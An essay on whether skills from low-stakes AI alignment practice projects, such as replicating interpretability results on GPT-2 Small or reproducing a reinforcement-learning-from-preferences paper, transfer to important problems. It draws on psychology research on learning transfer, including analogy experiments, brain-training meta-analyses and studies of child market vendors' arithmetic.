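# Whether skills from low-stakes AI safety projects transfer to important alignment problems

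## The argument for practice projects, and the terms needed to test it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people overseeing them. Newcomers usually begin with a *practice project*, which they do mainly to learn and whose result matters little in itself. They reproduce a known paper, work out how a tiny model functions, or pick a task from a beginner list. Experienced researchers often recommend this because they expect the practice to help later with problems that matter. Psychologists use the term *transfer* for the effect of learning one task on performance at another. The advice therefore rests on an empirical claim about transfer, though people in alignment have mostly argued about it from experience and analogy.

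### A month with a small model

A physics graduate who can program might want to work in *mechanistic interpretability*, the branch of alignment research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its weights and activations. A *neural network* is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way to an output, and they change with every input. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a set of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word.

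Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored many newcomers, advises them in *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with a model's internals. He says that to understand a paper properly, they should get hold of the model and test the paper's basic claims on it. A newcomer following this advice might pick GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that runs on a laptop, and test the known result that adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations can change the mood of what it writes.

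She collects 32 cheerful prompts and 32 sad ones, runs the model on each, and records the activations at a middle layer. Then she averages each set and subtracts:

*v* = (mean activation on cheerful prompts) − (mean activation on sad prompts)

While the model writes new text, she tries to add a multiple of *v* back in at the same layer. A larger language model rates how happy the new text sounds. The rating should rise, but at first it doesn't. After two days she finds that she has been adding *v* at the wrong layer, and the rating climbs once she fixes that.

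She went looking for a bug because she already knew what the result should be. She had spent the month on a *known-answer replication*, a project in which the trainee reproduces a published result. She can now certainly write code that reads and alters activations, and she is probably more suspicious of a flat line on a plot. It is much less clear that she has got any better at judging whether moods in GPT-2 Small were worth a month's work, since somebody else made that decision for her.

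GPT-2 Small falls between two kinds of model that often come up in arguments about practice. A *toy model* is a very small neural network that researchers train on an artificial task, such as sorting a short list of numbers, so that they can study it fully. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The largest version of GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019 but no longer is.

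### Two versions of the training argument

One version of the argument comes from a critic of mainstream interpretability, who tried to reconstruct the field's unspoken justification. In this reconstruction, some problems are more important than the ones people currently study, but are too hard to attack yet. Researchers who start with simpler problems build up knowledge, skills and tools, and learn which strange behaviours have boring explanations and can be ignored later. This makes the hard problems easier when they return to them. The critic thought this was probably somewhat true, but objected that people go from claiming that work "might address the hard part one day" to claiming that it "addresses the hard part".

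The other version of the argument is about individual trainees, and it appeared in a comment on *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023). SERI MATS, now called MATS, pairs aspiring alignment researchers with established ones for a few months. The letter, by a software engineer with ten years' experience, argued that newcomers spent too much effort on machine learning courses and too little on cognitive science and the philosophy of science, and that people doing interpretability by hand should pick experiments that test a particular theory of neural networks. A commenter, who did not claim to speak for the programme, replied that people often took these interpretability projects from Nanda's list of open problems and did them to build skill. The commenter added that people in traditional sciences often spend years on toy problems that "no serious researcher would work on",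 because that is how they improve, but didn't think alignment newcomers should necessarily take that long. A reply said that the commenter was assuming the listed problems are easier than theory-testing ones, and that perhaps nobody had ever checked.

The comparison with traditional sciences supports practice projects less than it seems to. Physics students spend years on exercises, and some of them become good physicists, but this doesn't show how good they would have become by some other route. The exercises also depend on physicists broadly agreeing about what a good problem is and what would count as solving it. The letter-writer called alignment *pre-paradigmatic*, meaning that it lacks agreed problems, methods and standards of success, an idea that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In such a field, a trainee can become fluent in a method that later researchers drop,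 and she has no textbook to help her avoid this. The label probably fits only some of alignment. If so, the comparison with physics may hold for the parts that resemble ordinary experimental science and fail for the rest.

### Findings, tools and people

The critic's reconstruction runs "knowledge, skills and tools" together, and a lot of confusion starts there. Suppose the newcomer's month succeeds. Three different things might then carry over to a frontier model:

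- The finding might carry over: the larger model may also have a direction in its activations that governs mood.
- The tool might carry over: subtracting one average from another may be a useful method in the larger model, even if what it picks out there is something other than mood.
- Her skill might carry over: she may do better research on the larger model than she would have done without the month on GPT-2 Small.

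Any of these can happen without the others. A finding about GPT-2 Small could turn out to be a quirk of that model while the person who found it goes on to do excellent work. A method can spread so successfully that someone packages it in a software library, after which using it takes hardly any of the skill that went into developing it. Showing that a technique from small models also works on large ones supports the technique, but it is at best weak evidence that people who practise on small models become better researchers. The commenter's version of the training argument depends on that claim about people, which has the least direct evidence behind it.

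### Which skill, and for which problem

"Skill" is also too broad a term. The newcomer practised some engineering by getting the model to run and by writing and debugging code. She practised experimental habits, such as changing one thing at a time, running a control and trying to disprove a hypothesis she favoured. She may also have practised a little *research taste*, the judgement that guides open decisions in research, such as which problem to choose and when to stop. The term includes smaller decisions, such as whether to spend an afternoon investigating an odd result, though people often use it only for a talent for choosing problems.

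These skills should be kept apart because they have very different *feedback loops*. A feedback loop is the time and steps between making a decision and learning whether it was good. Nanda stresses in *Concrete Steps* that someone with the basics can run simple experiments on small models within minutes. They can therefore notice a bug almost at once, and a badly designed experiment within hours or days. Learning that a problem was badly chosen may take months. In one month of small projects, someone might learn a few hundred lessons about engineering and perhaps two about choosing problems.

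Important problems also need to be divided into two kinds. Much work on frontier models has a fairly clear aim, such as finding out whether a safety test that caught bad behaviour in last year's model still catches it in this year's. The obstacles are cost, scale, access and the messiness of large systems. In a *conceptual alignment problem*, the difficulty is finding the right question or definition, not running the experiment. For example, two participants in the thread under the open letter disagreed about corrigibility, roughly an AI's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. One doubted that it is a coherent concept, while the other thought it describes a real, if narrow, region among possible ways of thinking. Fluency with GPT-2 Small can't settle that disagreement, at least not directly.

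Some of the disagreement over engineering in the same thread disappears once the targets are separated. One commenter argued that engineering practice forces people to think concretely about complex systems, that fast experiments make it "harder to be wrong", and that solving alignment for present-day systems would be excellent practice for later ones. The letter-writer then narrowed the original claim, saying that hands-on engineering is useful to people who will build systems, but that for "theoretical-ish" alignment research, reading about other people's failures teaches more than years of making one's own. The two sides could agree about frontier models and still disagree about conceptual problems, where both relied only on experience and intuition.

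A third participant had a small piece of evidence in favour of practice. Over a hackathon weekend, this person built a system that asked ChatGPT to explain what individual neurons in a network respond to (a neuron is a single unit whose activation can be tracked). It found meaningful correlations for one or two neurons in fifty. The participant said the main lesson was that "what concept does this neuron correspond to?" is an inadequate question, something they already knew in theory but had never felt the force of. This is one person's report about one weekend, and understanding a known objection better still falls short of finding a better question. But it shows how practice of this sort could help with conceptual work.

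Crossing the skills with the targets gives six questions, and there is no reason to expect the same answer to all of them.

| Skill practised | Work on frontier models | Conceptual alignment problems |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Does coding for a small model make someone faster and more reliable on a very large one? | Does building things expose bad questions, or only keep people busy? |
| Experimental habits | Do careful habits survive when runs are expensive and nobody knows the answer? | Does practice at breaking hypotheses help with claims that no available experiment can test? |
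| Research taste | Does choosing among small projects improve the choice of large ones? | Does it help someone notice that the field is asking the wrong thing? |

*Near transfer* is transfer to a task closely related to the one practised. The newcomer would show it if she could now find a mood direction quickly in a somewhat larger language model. *Far transfer* is transfer to a task that shares little with the one practised. An example would be if her month of practice made her better at deciding whether corrigibility is a coherent idea. The distance between two tasks is hard to judge from the outside, so we can't assume that the left column of the table is near and the right column far. For example, code that runs across thousands of chips may have less in common with laptop code than the shared programming language suggests.

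Practice on one task can also make performance on another worse, which is called *negative transfer*. The newcomer learned that a flat rating means a bug. In a project with no known answer, a flat rating may be the correct result, and someone with her training might keep "fixing" the code until the expected effect appears. Practice can also harm research taste. Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, observes in *Research Taste Exercises* that many researchers start on a problem "more due to circumstance than contemplated decision" and then find it hard to leave. A first practice project is such a circumstance. Olah suggests taking a week or two, every year or two, to ask what one would work on if starting from scratch. But he also counts a lack of research knowledge and "intimacy" among the failures of taste, and hours spent studying a small model presumably provide some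 of both.

The *streetlight effect* is the tendency to search where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. Critics say much interpretability research does this. Quick, clear feedback makes a project good practice, but it may also train people to prefer problems that offer such feedback.

Organisers can build feedback into a project by setting a *planted-answer task*, in which investigators look for an answer the organisers already know. For example, organisers might train a model to have a hidden goal and ask a team to find it. The team faces the uncertainty of real research but learns afterwards whether it was right. A *proxy task* is a measurable task that researchers use in place of a goal they cannot yet test directly. Doing well on a proxy task is useful only to the extent that the task resembles the goal.

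### What a mentor adds

Some of what a good researcher knows may not fit in a guide. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge a person can use but has not put fully into words, such as an experienced programmer's sense that a result looks too clean. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, writes that producing a researcher often requires apprenticeship with scarce mentors, including "illegible knowledge transfer". ("Transfer" there means passing knowledge between people, not carrying a skill between tasks.) The letter-writer distrusted this route, calling it learning by "osmosis". It depends heavily on how good the mentor is, and a university student has years of contact with an adviser where a MATS participant has months. The letter-writer proposed teaching research skills directly in seminars instead. That would be a clear improvement if people can put most research skill into words, but would not help much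 otherwise.

*Deliberate practice* means repeated practice on tasks designed to improve a specific skill, with prompt feedback and usually a teacher. The newcomer got prompt feedback during her month, but she had no teacher, nobody had designed the project around a weakness of hers, and she did most parts of it only once. Where there is evidence that deliberate practice works, we can't assume it applies to a month like hers.

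### Why successful trainees prove little

Many people who began with practice projects now do respected research. It is natural to credit the projects, but the inference is weak. Write *Y*₁ for how well a person does on an important problem after the practice, and *Y*₀ for how well the same person would have done after spending that time some other way. The effect of practice is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, and nobody ever observes both for one person. What people see is the gap between those who trained and those who didn't, and that gap has two parts:

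observed gap = (average *Y*₁ − *Y*₀ among trainees) + (average *Y*₀ of trainees − average *Y*₀ of everyone else)

The last bracket is the head start. Training programmes try to admit the most able applicants, and the better they do this, the larger the head start. Kidd put the MATS acceptance rate at about 15%, and by summer 2025 it had fallen to 4.3% of those who started an application.

A programme that selects strong applicants can look much more effective than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people apply and a programme takes 15. Later, 10 of those 15 (67%) get research jobs, compared with 17 of the 85 it turned away (20%). If the programme chose well, perhaps 9 of its 15 would have got jobs anyway, and the training accounts for one additional job.

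The stories that newcomers read also come disproportionately from people who succeeded. Kidd himself mentions a high drop-out rate on the way to becoming a researcher, and people who leave after months of practice projects rarely write about it.

Trainees' estimates of their own improvement are only weak evidence of what practice projects teach. After one cohort, MATS scholars on average rated their own gain at 1.53 points out of 10 for depth of technical skill and 1.35 for research taste. These ratings are modest and believable, but they come from people who had just spent months in the programme, and they don't show how much of the gain came from the projects rather than from mentors, peers or the passage of time. Mentors judged 77% of the 56 scholars they assessed capable of a first-author paper at a top conference, but this measures ability rather than improvement, and some of those scholars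 could surely have written such a paper when they arrived. Comparing cohorts is also unreliable, because later ones have had much better AI coding assistants.

A comparison group would remove most of these problems. A programme could draw lots among applicants it cannot confidently rank, so that the two groups start out equal on average. Ideally, those not chosen for practice projects would form an *active control group*, which does a different activity so that both groups have the same expectations and get the same attention. They might spend the same month with the same mentors, either reading and criticising research plans or working directly on a hard problem. Afterwards, everyone would attempt an unfamiliar task, and judges who did not know which group each person was in would mark the results. The comparison would include people who quit.

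For a newcomer, the most important comparison is between practicing first and starting directly on the hard problem. If 150 hours of practice save her 50 hours on the project she cares about, her skills have transferred, but she has still spent 100 hours more than if she had started there. The practice is worthwhile only if it also saves time on later projects, if each hour of it takes less of a mentor's time, or if she could not have started on the real problem without it. Any of these is plausible for engineering, but they are mostly guesses for research taste.

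Nobody seems to have run a trial like this on alignment trainees. A convincing one would be hard to run because each cohort has only a few dozen people and outcomes take years to appear. Psychologists and education researchers have found it easier to run these trials on skills such as chess and arithmetic.

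## Brain training, chess lessons and market arithmetic: how far learning carries

In 1901 two American psychologists, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, reported experiments on whether practice at one mental task improves performance at others. In one, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They got better at it, but improved less on other shapes of about the same size. Even with rectangles, guessing with constant correction and guessing without it were largely separate abilities. One participant transferred more of the improvement to other shapes than the rest did. This person had noticed that they tended to guess too low and got into the habit of adding a little, which works for triangles as well as rectangles.

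Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two share *identical elements*, such as a habit or an idea. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) infer from this theory that near transfer should be common and far transfer rare. For example, knowing how to cook spaghetti Bolognese helps with cooking chicken pasta, but mathematics and Latin have much less in common.

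On this view, the newcomer who spent a month on GPT-2 Small should ask which parts of that work she will use again. She will need code for recording activations in almost any interpretability project, and her suspicion of flat lines might be useful there too. The theory can't predict much more than this, because it gives no way to count shared elements beforehand, and after a successful transfer someone can nearly always point to an element the two tasks shared. But under this theory, people who recommend practice have to name what they expect to carry over.

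### A doctor, a general and a hint

Two tasks can share an element without the learner noticing. Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* with the *radiation problem*, a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue they pass through. Weak rays would harm neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

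Few people think of the answer, which is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before attempting the problem, some of the students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. So he splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. His solution is the same as the one for the tumour, with soldiers in place of rays.

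| What the students had before the problem | Share who proposed converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| The fortress story in front of them, and a hint that it might help | 76% |
| The fortress story and two irrelevant ones, from memory, no hint | 20% |
| The same three stories from memory, with a hint | 92% |
| The fortress story alone, from memory, before a hint | 41% |
| The same students, after a hint | 76% in total |

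The hint was only that an earlier story might be useful, so the students still had to work out how. The two groups who memorised three stories were small, with 15 students in one and 12 in the other, but they remembered the fortress story about equally well. The unprompted students didn't realise that a story from a memory test had anything to do with a medical puzzle.

A trainee often gets the hint from a mentor, who might remark that a strange result looks like the wrong-layer bug the trainee had last month. Such hints are a good reason to have a mentor, but they make it hard to judge from supervised work how much the trainee would transfer on her own.

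Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, looked for ways to do without the hint. They gave students two stories with the same hidden structure and asked some of them to write down how the stories were alike. Of those who made the comparison, 47% then solved the radiation problem unprompted, against 16% of those who only read the stories. But in a second experiment, students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem, and only 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it unprompted, about what one would expect with no story at all. When students came back a week later to a different room, the figure was 7%. After a hint, the totals for the comparison group rose to 71% in the half-hour condition and 47% in the one-week condition.

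Catrambone and Holyoak did eventually get unprompted transfer when the test came a week later in a different setting. It took three stories instead of two, detailed questions that pointed students to the structure the stories shared, and a slight rewording of the radiation problem to make that structure clearer. A training programme could copy the extra examples and the questions, for instance by asking trainees to compare three finished projects and write down what they had in common. It couldn't copy the rewording, since new research problems don't come phrased to resemble old ones.

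People retain far more from a month of work than from a one-page story, so these percentages are not good estimates for alignment trainees. The experiments are probably more useful for the distinction they draw between having a skill and noticing when to use it.

Gick and Holyoak also saw something like negative transfer. In one experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves before trying the tumour problem. Some had the general send small groups down a single road, one after another. Of those 24 students, 10 later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. This doesn't work, because the healthy tissue still receives the same treatment as the tumour. Students had to write down even the ideas they rejected, though, so some of them may have seen the flaw. Reading the full fortress story also led students to propose fewer other solutions,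 1.2 on average compared with 2.1 for students with no story. That is harmless when the analogy is the right one, but people can also become fixed on a practised method when it is the wrong one.

### What an effect of 0.12 means

A more ambitious claim is that hard mental work improves the mind in general, so it hardly matters what people practise on. Psychologists have tested this many times, mostly with games, music and memory exercises. A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many studies, and a *second-order* meta-analysis pools meta-analyses. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) summarises a second-order meta-analysis that combined 14 meta-analyses, with 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The participants had trained their working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), played video games, or taken lessons in music or chess.

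The average effect on distant abilities was 0.12. The unit here is the *standard deviation*, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

effect size = (average score of trained group − average score of comparison group) / standard deviation of scores

On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 points, 0.12 is a little under 2 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. If you picked one trained and one untrained person at random, the trained one would have the higher score about 53% of the time.

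Even that seems to be an illusion. When Gobet and Sala counted only studies with active control groups and corrected for publication bias (positive results get published more easily than null ones), the average fell to 0.00. Figures for different kinds of training and trainee ranged from −0.03 to 0.02. In the meta-analyses of music lessons that Sala and Gobet report, children who had lessons came out 0.25 ahead of children who did nothing special, but only 0.03 ahead of children who did some other activity, so most of the apparent benefit probably came from the novelty and attention.

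Near transfer held up under the same test. Children who trained their working memory beat active controls by 0.44 standard deviations on other memory tasks, enough to move an average child to about the 67th percentile. Their gain over children who did nothing was almost the same, at 0.46, so expecting to improve can't explain much of it.

Chess is perhaps the closest of these activities to a practice project, because it involves planning and checking, and teachers often defend it in similar terms. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, compared 233 Italian schoolchildren who had 25 hours of chess lessons, 25 hours of checkers lessons or ordinary school. On a six-question mathematics test afterwards, the adjusted averages were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for checkers and 1.83 for ordinary school, and chance could easily explain the differences.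 The study assigned whole classes to groups without randomising them, and such a short test could easily miss a small gain. A much larger randomised trial in England, with 1,965 children learning chess and 1,900 in the comparison group, also found no difference in mathematics, science or literacy a year after the lessons ended.

In a second, much smaller Italian experiment, chess or the board game Go replaced 15 hours of mathematics and science. This is closer to the newcomer's choice between practising and starting on the real problem. The class that kept its ordinary lessons had the highest adjusted score, 2.60, against 2.30 for chess and 1.63 for Go. But each group had only one class, and the difference between chess and ordinary lessons could easily be due to chance.

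These results weaken the case for recommending a toy model on the ground that any rigorous project teaches people to think. Most people who recommend toy models are making a narrower claim. Gobet and Sala count the step from algebra to geometry as near transfer, and the step from GPT-2 Small to a larger language model looks no bigger. If so, it belongs to the category where training works. But two tasks can belong to the same school subject, use the same operations on the same numbers, and still be less alike than they look.

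### Potatoes, onions and 918 ÷ 7

Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 pupils at nearby schools who had no experience of selling. Most of the working children were also still at school. In the markets, researchers posed as shoppers and asked for odd quantities, so that the children couldn't simply remember the price. One might buy 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note:

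- potatoes: 0.8 × 20 = 16 rupees
- onions: 1.4 × 15 = 21 rupees
- total: 16 + 21 = 37 rupees
- change: 200 − 37 = 163 rupees

Of the 201 children in the Kolkata study, between 95% and 98% got each sale right by their second try, and most did it in their heads. The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the same children a standard school test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, such as 918 by 7. In Delhi, 15% of the working children could, compared with 56% of the schoolchildren who did not work.

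The comparison is imperfect because the sale involves no division. Subtraction is a better match, since every seller has to give change, yet only 54% of the Kolkata children could do two written subtractions of two-digit numbers. In a later experiment, Banerjee and colleagues gave working children additions and multiplications with the same numbers, either as bare sums or in a concrete setting. The children got 72% right in the concrete setting and 64% as bare sums. This eight-point drop is real, but far smaller than the gap between the sales and the school test. Much of that larger gap may come from the operations and written methods the school test required, and the rest from abstraction. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong.

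The Delhi researchers also gave the working children problems that were progressively less like their usual trade. 96% correctly worked out an imaginary sale of their own goods at their own prices. The share fell to 88% with a new price, 69% with a second item at a new price, and 61% when the goods also came in unfamiliar units (by the piece instead of by weight, for example). Some of the decline is due to the later problems having more steps. But the children also changed how they worked. Only 4% used pen and paper for an item from their own store, compared with 41% for the problem with unfamiliar units. Banerjee and colleagues think that when a problem looks like school, the children abandon methods they are good at for school methods they have never mastered.

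If the children had only failed to notice that their market methods applied, a hint should have helped, as it did in the radiation problem. The researchers suggested that the children imagine an abstract sum as a sale and, separately, that they round the numbers. Neither suggestion made a noticeable difference. Encouragement reduced the children's stress but didn't improve their subtraction. Pointing out the connection was therefore not enough for these children. They would presumably have needed practice connecting the two kinds of arithmetic.

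The schoolchildren had the opposite problem. In a pretend market with a time limit and no paper, only 10% gave the right change. Both groups also heard a word problem about a boy who takes 200 rupees to market and buys two vegetables. On the first attempt, 36% of the working children and 1% of the schoolchildren could say how much money he had left. With paper and no time limit, many schoolchildren solved multiplications such as 24 × 8 by adding a column of 24s. Banerjee told MIT News, in *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work*, that these children "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it". A trainee who has run somebody else's interpretability notebook from top to bottom may also have learned a procedure without understanding it.

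Nobody assigned children to markets or classrooms at random, and the schoolchildren in Delhi were on average a full grade ahead, so the gaps between the two groups partly reflect which children end up working. The comparisons within the working group are more trustworthy. They are also more relevant here because they show people losing accuracy in a subject they are good at.

### Where learning did carry

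*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a field split between researchers who rarely find transfer and researchers who think it is everywhere if you know where to look. The second group has some good evidence.

The strongest recent case of learning carrying over to another subject comes from a trial in 30 American schools. Researchers randomly assigned some of the schools to a three-year reading programme for the first three grades, in which children read about science and social studies and built up connected knowledge of each topic. Because of the pandemic, the other schools also received the third year of the programme, so the trial compares three years with one. The programme improved reading. It also raised scores in mathematics, which it did not teach, and the gain was still there in Grade 4, 14 months after the programme ended.

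Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, asked where the gain came from. They analysed 2,073 of the pupils and put it at 0.14 standard deviations. Their model splits this into two routes:

total effect on mathematics = (effect on reading × link from reading to mathematics) + everything else

0.14 ≈ (0.13 × 0.56) + 0.08 (the figures are rounded)

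About half the gain came through better reading. This makes sense because the tests were mostly word problems. In one, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which is 879 more than on Thursday, and the pupil must find Thursday's order. The problem takes a single subtraction, 1,251 − 879 = 372, but a weak reader could easily see the word "more" and add.

The 0.14 gain is better supported than the 0.12 that vanished under better controls, though it is hardly larger. The researchers assigned schools by lottery, the pupils in the programme had started out slightly behind the others, and the benefit showed up in standardised tests more than a year later, so excitement over a new activity seems an unlikely explanation. The split into two halves is less certain than the total, because the researchers did not randomly assign which children became better readers, and some other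 ability could explain both scores. Gilbert and Kim tested enjoyment of reading and social and emotional skills as alternative routes, and neither explained any of the gain.

This result is consistent with Thorndike and Woodworth's account, because reading is an element of a mathematics test made of word problems. The trial therefore supports transfer between subjects that seem very different, as long as the second task uses the skill. An effect of that size also took three years of teaching.

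Gilbert and Kim list other positive findings, including one from a 2019 meta-analysis by Scherer and colleagues on learning to program. Programming is closer to the daily work of an alignment trainee than chess is. But someone applying the finding to practice projects should ask what the comparison groups were doing, since that question undermined the music results. The effect of learning to program at all may also be much larger than the effect of one more project on someone who already programs well.

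The evidence on statistical reasoning comes from adults and is even closer to this report's question. Catrambone and Holyoak cite experiments in which people learned an abstract statistical rule together with examples and then often applied it to new problems without prompting. In 1988 Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett reported that graduate students in psychology and medicine became much better at statistical and methodological reasoning about everyday problems, while chemistry students did not. The students chose their own subjects, so the comparison wasn't randomised, but the contrast with chemistry suggests that something more specific than a few years of hard study was responsible. Psychologists and doctors constantly have to draw conclusions from messy evidence about people, whereas chemists can often control the conditions of an experiment. If this explains the difference, it counts against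 transfer from toy models, which researchers build so that they can control everything.

### Two distances from a toy model

The discussion so far has relied heavily on *near* and *far*, which are vague terms. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame this vagueness for a century of unresolved argument. They replace the single distance with nine dimensions, three about what a person learned and six about the setting in which they use it. The entries below use these dimensions to compare two moves that the newcomer might make after a month or two with a toy model. They involve some guesswork because the scheme was not designed for AI research.

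| Dimension | To work on a frontier model | To a conceptual alignment problem |
|---|---|---|
| Type of skill | Mostly specific procedures, such as recording and altering activations | Mostly general principles, such as looking for a counterexample |
| What should improve | Speed and accuracy, which others can check | The quality of a question or definition, which is hard to score |
| What she must remember unprompted | Fairly little, as the task itself calls for the method | A lot, as nothing in the task points back to the toy model |
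| Field of knowledge | The same, with more engineering | Partly philosophy or mathematics |
| Physical setting | From a laptop to large shared computers | Possibly the same desk |
| Time between practice and use | Months | Months or years |
| Purpose | From learning to results that others rely on | From learning to open-ended inquiry |
| Social setting | From working alone to a large team | Often alone or with a few critics |
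| Form of the work | Code and plots in both | From code and plots to prose and proofs |

Work on a frontier model takes place in a very different physical and social setting from work on a toy model. A conceptual problem might be tackled at the same desk with the same two colleagues, and still be harder to transfer skills to because of the top three rows of the table. The row on unprompted memory seems especially important given the radiation problem. Someone looking for a bug in a larger model knows she is debugging, which reminds her of what she learned. But if she is wondering whether corrigibility is a coherent idea, nothing reminds her that her question resembles the vague one she once asked about a neuron.

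The scheme gives no weights, so she can't use it to judge whether a change of team matters more than a change from code to prose. It also works better for engineering than for experimental habits, which are general principles even when someone learns them on one small model. Physics educators have tested more directly whether such habits carry over from one laboratory course to another.

Barnett and Ceci also think it is misguided to put a single number on far transfer when the studies differ so much. Gobet and Sala have a serious reply, because they checked whether the different kinds of training had different true effects and found that chance explained all the variation between them. But this answers the objection only for the kinds of training and tests in their data. In those studies, people played games, took music lessons or did memory exercises, and researchers then measured their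 mental abilities or school attainment. None of the studies tested how people trained for a profession then did on a harder part of the same job.

The null results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that working on toy models makes someone smarter, but only weak evidence against the idea that it makes her better at interpretability. Still, skill at one technical task may not transfer fully to another. Sala and Gobet cite research in which skill transferred only partly between cardiology and neurology, or from one set of chess openings to another. They explain that experts rely on a huge stock of familiar patterns, which become more specific as skill grows. A neurologist examining a heart patient can still use her general medical knowledge, but many of the patterns she recognises instantly don't help. If interpretability works the same way, a fifth month on toy models would add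 less transferable skill than the first.

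## Reproducing a reinforcement learning paper: what happens to engineering skill

If early practice teaches more transferable skills than later practice does, what someone learns in the first few months deserves a close look. Matthew Rahtz left an unusually full record. He had seen people recommend reproducing papers as a way to get better at machine learning, so he tried it as a side project. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), he writes that the project took eight months, though he had expected about three and had meant that as a pessimistic estimate.

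### Learning from pairs of video clips

The paper was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. Normally a programmer writes the rule that calculates the reward, but some goals, such as a good backflip, are easy to recognise and hard to write a rule for. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a second neural network, the *reward predictor*, to score behaviour so that the clip people prefer tends to get the higher total:

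chance that a person prefers clip A = e^(total for A) / (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))

If clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. If the person picks B, training raises B's total relative to A's. Meanwhile, the agent learns from the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour provides clips for further comparisons. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

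OpenAI researchers soon applied the idea to language models, with people comparing two pieces of text instead of two clips, and it became a standard step in training chatbots such as ChatGPT. The method Rahtz picked turned out to be very important, but that doesn't show whether reproducing it made him a better researcher.

### Months of silent failure

Rahtz lost a couple of months to a mistake much like the wrong layer that took two days from the newcomer with GPT-2 Small. His agents weren't learning, and nothing in the program's output pointed to the reason. The program sent screen images to two training processes, one for the agent and one for the reward predictor. He had forgotten *normalisation* for the second, which meant the images weren't rescaled to a range of values the network handles well. The predictor's accuracy looked fine, so he had little reason to suspect it.

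He found the problem almost by accident, after noticing that training went much better when he gave the network the difference between successive frames of the game instead of the frames themselves. He couldn't see why this should matter so much in such a simple game, so he didn't just accept the improvement and move on. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the background, which suggested to him that something was wrong with the scale of the raw images.

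Other bugs were just as hard to notice. The reward predictor has to treat both clips in a pair identically, but Rahtz's *dropout*, a technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, switched off different units for each clip. When he corrected this, training stopped working altogether, although the predictor was as accurate as before. He also ignored a small, unexplained drop in the program's speed, so for several months he missed a bug in how its parallel parts ran together.

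Near the end he ran three more copies of a job that had already worked, in which the agent only had to move a dot to the centre of a square. Only one succeeded. Reinforcement learning depends so much on random starting conditions that his earlier success had been partly luck, and he now had to repeat every run several times before he could trust the result.

This made testing ideas expensive. Training an agent to play the video game Pong took about 10 hours with 16 worker processes running in parallel, so three repeats used:

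16 × 10 × 3 = 480 hours of processor time, or about $15

He spent about $850 on computing over the eight months, even though his university gave him some for free. Debugging took up most of his working time. Getting the program to work in even a supposedly simple game took four times as long as writing the first version.

### Thinking more and running less

In his earlier programming, Rahtz could test a guess within seconds, so it made sense to try the first idea that came to mind. He kept doing this when each run took 10 hours. He would guess at the cause, start a run, find the next morning that it had failed, and guess again, sometimes for a week. He worked faster once he began to list every explanation he could think of, judge how likely each was, and start a run only when he knew which result would best tell them apart. Sometimes he spent several days thinking without running anything.

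He began keeping a much more detailed log of what he was trying to produce, his thoughts about the current problem, the runs in progress and what he wanted to learn from each, and the results. He also recorded as many measurements per run as he could. Before starting a run, he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined that it had failed, fixed the most likely cause, and asked again.

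Rahtz classes all this as engineering, but much of it belongs under experimental habits. Choosing the run that best separates two explanations is experimental design, even when both explanations are about his own code. This was easier for him than it would be in original research because he knew the published method worked and could treat every failure as his own mistake.

He felt that the project had improved his engineering a lot and made him better at recognising common mistakes in reinforcement learning code. But he had actually wanted to get better at research, and he didn't think he had improved much at that. He had come to think that the harder part of research is finding ideas that are interesting but also concrete and tractable, which takes a wide knowledge of concepts and good taste. He suspected that he would have gained more of both by reading influential papers and writing critical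 analyses of them. For someone who wants to improve at engineering and research together, he suggests trying to extend an interesting paper that comes with clean code.

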